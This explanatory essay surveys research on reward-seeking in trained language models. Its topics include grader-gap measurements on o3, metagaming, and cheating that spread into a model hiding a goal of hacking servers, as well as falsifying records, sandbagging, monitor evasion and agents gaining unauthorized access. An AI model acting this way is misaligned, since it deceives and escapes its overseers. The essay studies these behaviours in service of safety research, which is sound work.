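Testing one belief about what graders reward isn't enough to show that a model is trying to please them. Suppose the documents state that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts to write more of them. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like list comprehensions, or be using them more only because it recently saw the term in training.

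The researchers therefore train two copies and set the grader against another authority. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions while OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops, the longer alternative. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $\neg f$ is its opposite, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is the other authority. If the first copy uses list comprehensions 70% of the time and the second uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. If both use them 60% of the time, the gap is zero, regardless of the model's general preference for them. A model that follows its developer over its grader has a negative gap.

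Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gap favoured the authority it had been trained to please. A version that the safety organization Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed much less, but Redwood had also judged that its training had a weaker effect.

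They then applied the method to o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, at several stages of its capability training and before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued. The gap stayed near zero when the two authorities were a user and a developer, or either of these and a fictional European law. The model had therefore become more responsive to graders specifically rather than to authority in general.

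The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
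|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the copies that believed honesty was rewarded with those that believed the opposite shows that training had made the model's honesty much more conditional on that belief. If developers had tested only the first group, they would have seen promise-breaking fall from 24% to 9% and might have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

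The experiment shows that training for capability can produce a model that is very sensitive to its grader. It doesn't show what an ethics score would have taught these checkpoints, because they had received no ethics training. If developers add an ethics score after capability training, it may mostly change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. That possibility is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's June results, but it doesn't refute them. The obvious next experiment is to compare grader gaps in models with and without trait training, which nobody has yet reported.

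#### Reasoning about graders after safety training

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, offers some evidence about what happens later. "Metagaming" is their term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. They compared the late capability checkpoint of o3 with the version that OpenAI released after safety training:

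| Test | Responses with metagaming | Responses with misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |

The results for falsifying records look excellent, but one would expect them whether safety training had changed the model's aims or the model had learned to reason about its grader without writing the reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened. On the other two tests, safety training clearly left a lot of reasoning about graders in place.

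Metagaming isn't misconduct by itself, and a model can think about its grader and then ignore it. Metagaming also seems rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations. But people can only count the reasoning that a model writes down. Contrastive SDF measures behaviour, so it can detect reward-seeking that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

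The method in *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* might not work forever. A reader in the forum discussion wonders whether it works partly because developers don't yet use it in training, so models have had no reason to become suspicious of the documents. If developers started rewarding models for a small grader gap, models could learn to game that measure too.

#### Why training might favour reward-seeking

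A narrow habit helps only on some tasks. Learning to avoid one kind of private database doesn't help an agent with a mathematics problem, but working out what the grader rewards can help with both. *Physics of RL* explores this idea in a simple mathematical model where more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate. Enough variety can make it dominant even if it is very rare at first. When the initial probability of reward-seeking and the variety of training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary where reward-seeking becomes dominant is close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in initial probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

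This is a toy model, but its conclusion fits what happened to o3. An ethics score may still be useful. "Be honest" is also a general policy, and if graders reliably reward honesty, it can get nearly as much reward as reward-seeking does. Reward-seeking has the advantage when the scores are wrong, for example when a correctness score rewards a broken promise. If this reasoning is right, accurate ethics scores make training more likely to favor honest motivations, though I know of no experiment that measures how accurate the scores would have to be.

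Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motivations that training could favour. A model might instead aim for whatever makes its present behaviour more likely to survive training. Such a model would be hard to distinguish from a reward-seeker during training, but it might behave differently afterwards. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise.

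### When cheating spreads

Even when correctness and ethics are scored separately, training on one can affect the other, because both scores change the same model. Anthropic demonstrated this in November 2025 by giving a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then training it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined bad actors, which nobody had trained it to do.

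Tech.co's *Study*, a news report on the experiment, describes how the model, when asked about its goals, reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to be helpful to humans. A judge that scored only the answer would probably have given it a high ethics score.

The researchers' explanation is that training had rewarded the model for one kind of misbehaviour, and the model generalized to other kinds. This makes it more plausible that good conduct spreads too, as the transfer hypothesis holds, since there's no obvious reason why only bad conduct should.

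The prompt's description of cheating affected what the model learned. When the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in the training environment but misbehaviour elsewhere was not, it kept cheating in training but behaved normally elsewhere. They call this inoculation prompting. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, it almost eliminated blatant misalignment, and Anthropic already uses it to train Claude. Strict instructions not to cheat made sabotage and lying more likely.

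That last, seemingly paradoxical result has a plausible explanation. When the prompt forbids cheating but the tests still reward it, each update rewards the model for breaking an explicit rule. When the prompt permits cheating, the same code breaks no rule, so the model has less misconduct to generalize from.

The same problem could affect an agent compiling the contact list. If the instructions forbid using private records but training scores only correctness, every accurate list built from private records teaches the agent that disobeying instructions is rewarded. Developers who state an ethical rule should therefore score compliance with it, because an unscored rule may do more harm than no rule. This is an inference from the coding experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it for privacy rules.

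Misconduct learned in training doesn't always spread to other behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran some of Anthropic's tests on o3 checkpoints and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. Successful reward hacking had stayed rare during that part of o3's training, so the model had less cheating to generalize from. The comparison suggests a model can become sensitive to its grader without becoming generally malicious.

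#### Keeping the cheating in a removable part

When an ethics score is used to penalize cheating, the penalty applies only to cheats the monitor detects, so training can favour those it misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose a different use for the monitor's verdict, a method they call GRAFT, in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in October.

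In GRAFT, a response that the monitor flags still changes the model, but the change goes into a designated set of extra parameters that developers delete after training. Cheating that fools the monitor earns no more reward than cheating it catches, so the method puts less pressure on the model to learn to hide its cheating.

Removing the extra parameters could prevent even cheats the monitor was unable to detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This is possibly because detected and undetected cheats depended on some of the same learned features, so deleting those features disabled both. Hu and colleagues tested only small models and simple monitors, but their results suggest that an ethics score can be useful outside the reward if it is used to control where the model stores what it learns.

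### The part that talks and the part that acts

In September 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, proposed another way good behaviour could be misleading. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, he argues that the part of a model that talks to users, seems eager to obey and apologizes for mistakes does not control the part that writes code or prose.

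Yudkowsky compares the talking part of a model to Friedrich-Werner von der Schulenburg, Germany's ambassador in Moscow in 1941. Schulenburg seems to have sincerely wanted peace and passed on Berlin's reassurances to the Soviets in good faith. But he didn't control the German army, and he learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

Yudkowsky describes something different from reward-seeking, in which a model applies one strategy to both its words and its actions. In his account, a model can be sincerely cooperative in conversation and still act badly, because different processes produce the conversation and the actions.

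Yudkowsky bases the claim on what he personally observed of two models from August 2026, Fable 5 and Sol 5.6, and on that summer's incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes agents that broke loose within OpenAI, reached the internet and were hacking other companies by July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude models also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, during security tests. Anthropic blames its own operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

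These incidents show that models which are polite in conversation can act badly, but they don't show why. The Claude models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking, and reward-seeking could also produce such behaviour. These models also have no separate "talker", since the same parameters produce the apology and the code. The "parts" can only be different patterns of processing that different contexts bring out.

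Other evidence is mixed. In the experiment described earlier, models' predictions of their own behaviour barely correlated with what they did, as expected under Yudkowsky's account. But when the late o3 checkpoint chose whether to break its promise, the choice was often stated openly in its reasoning, and at least in those cases its action matched the text.

Confessions reward an honest report without affecting the reward for the action. They remain useful if the reporting process has good information about what the model did, even if it has no control over the action. If that information is poor, an honest confession may still leave out the worst of what the model did. OpenAI's finding that most failed confessions came from confusion or ignorance is therefore a little worrying.

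#### Whether scoring by prompt could cause the split

If scoring by prompt gives ethics scores mostly to conversations and correctness scores mostly to agents' tasks, a model could learn to treat privacy differently in the two settings. Training discourages disrespect for privacy in conversations, while in agents' tasks it reinforces any use of private records that makes the list more accurate. The model can score well in both settings this way because neither score penalizes the inconsistency.

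This is an inference, since none of these experiments set out to test it, but the Anthropic experiment offers some support. After the model had learned to cheat, the researchers gave it safety training on ordinary chat prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was one of the remedies that worked.

OpenAI's trait study is evidence against the idea that training on conversations affects only the part of the model that handles conversation. The study also used scoring by prompt, with trait scores for only 5% of the data. In the health-only run, all of these scores went to conversations about health, yet the model cheated less on code.

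The order of training may explain the difference. OpenAI's model received its trait scores alongside ordinary training, while Anthropic's had already learned to cheat before the safety training began. Shen's penalty for breaking limits also worked better when applied from the start than when added later as a repair. Another possibility is that OpenAI's conversations were harder and more varied than ordinary chat prompts. Scoring by prompt seems to risk a split without making one inevitable. The health-only model scored 40% on impossible coding tasks, so transfer can be substantial and still leave a lot of cheating.

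#### Whether scoring every response would prevent it

Giving every response both scores would remove the most direct incentive for a model to be considerate in conversation but ruthless at work. An agent that used private records to complete a task would lose ethics points even if it earned correctness points. I expect this would help, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would be enough.

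The ethics judge would still have to read the agent's log, because a judge that reads only the final message is grading the talker.

Even with the full log, scoring every response can't teach the model how to act when there is no grader, because every response in training has one. A model that seeks reward would behave well throughout training, so the scores would never correct its aims. Developers could look for this problem by measuring the grader gap before and after adding the ethics score. If the score had changed the model's aims, its conduct should depend less on what it believes the grader wants.

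A commenter on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests supplementing the usual check of the outcome with a score for how well the whole record of a response, including its reasoning, fits a written set of principles. Unlike an outcome score, this could favour good reasons as well as good results. The proposal is untested, and a model rewarded for showing good reasoning may learn to write it without acting on it.

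A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same conversations and agentic tasks. One copy would get ethics scores only for the conversations, and the other would get them for everything. Researchers would then compare the copies on new tasks, both when each believed its conduct would be graded and when it believed it wouldn't. If both behaved equally well in conversation but only the copy scored just on conversations misused private records during agentic tasks, the limited scoring would be the likely cause.

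### Measuring which pressures favour a trait

Such experiments compare models after training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a framework for studying how traits change during training. TSD quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They want to replace the mostly verbal arguments about what reinforcement learning favours with measurements that people can check.

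A simplified calculation, which is not TSD's own formula, shows why separate scores could help with this. Suppose a model produces 100 contact lists for the same request and uses private records for 20 of them. Of these 20 lists, 90% are correct, compared with 40% of the others. The average correctness score is therefore 0.5. The ethics score is 0 for a violation that the judge catches and 1 otherwise. The table shows how far each group's average score is from the overall mean:

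| Score | 20 lists from private records | 80 other lists |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Ethics, if the judge catches every violation | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Ethics, if the judge catches a quarter of them | −0.20 | +0.05 |

If training adds the correctness and ethics scores and the judge catches every violation, lists from private records score 0.40 below average, and the model learns to avoid them. If the judge catches only a quarter of violations, these lists score 0.20 above average, and the model learns to produce more of them despite the ethics score. With equal weights, the judge has to catch more than half of the violations for the ethics score to outweigh the advantage these lists have in correctness.

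With only the combined score, developers could see that training favoured using private records, but not that correctness was the cause or that a better judge might fix the problem. The calculation works because developers can tell from the log which lists used private records. Reward-seeking is harder to count because a reward-seeker and an honest model can produce the same log. Researchers would need another way to estimate reward-seeking, perhaps measuring the grader gap at regular intervals, before they could work out which score was increasing it.
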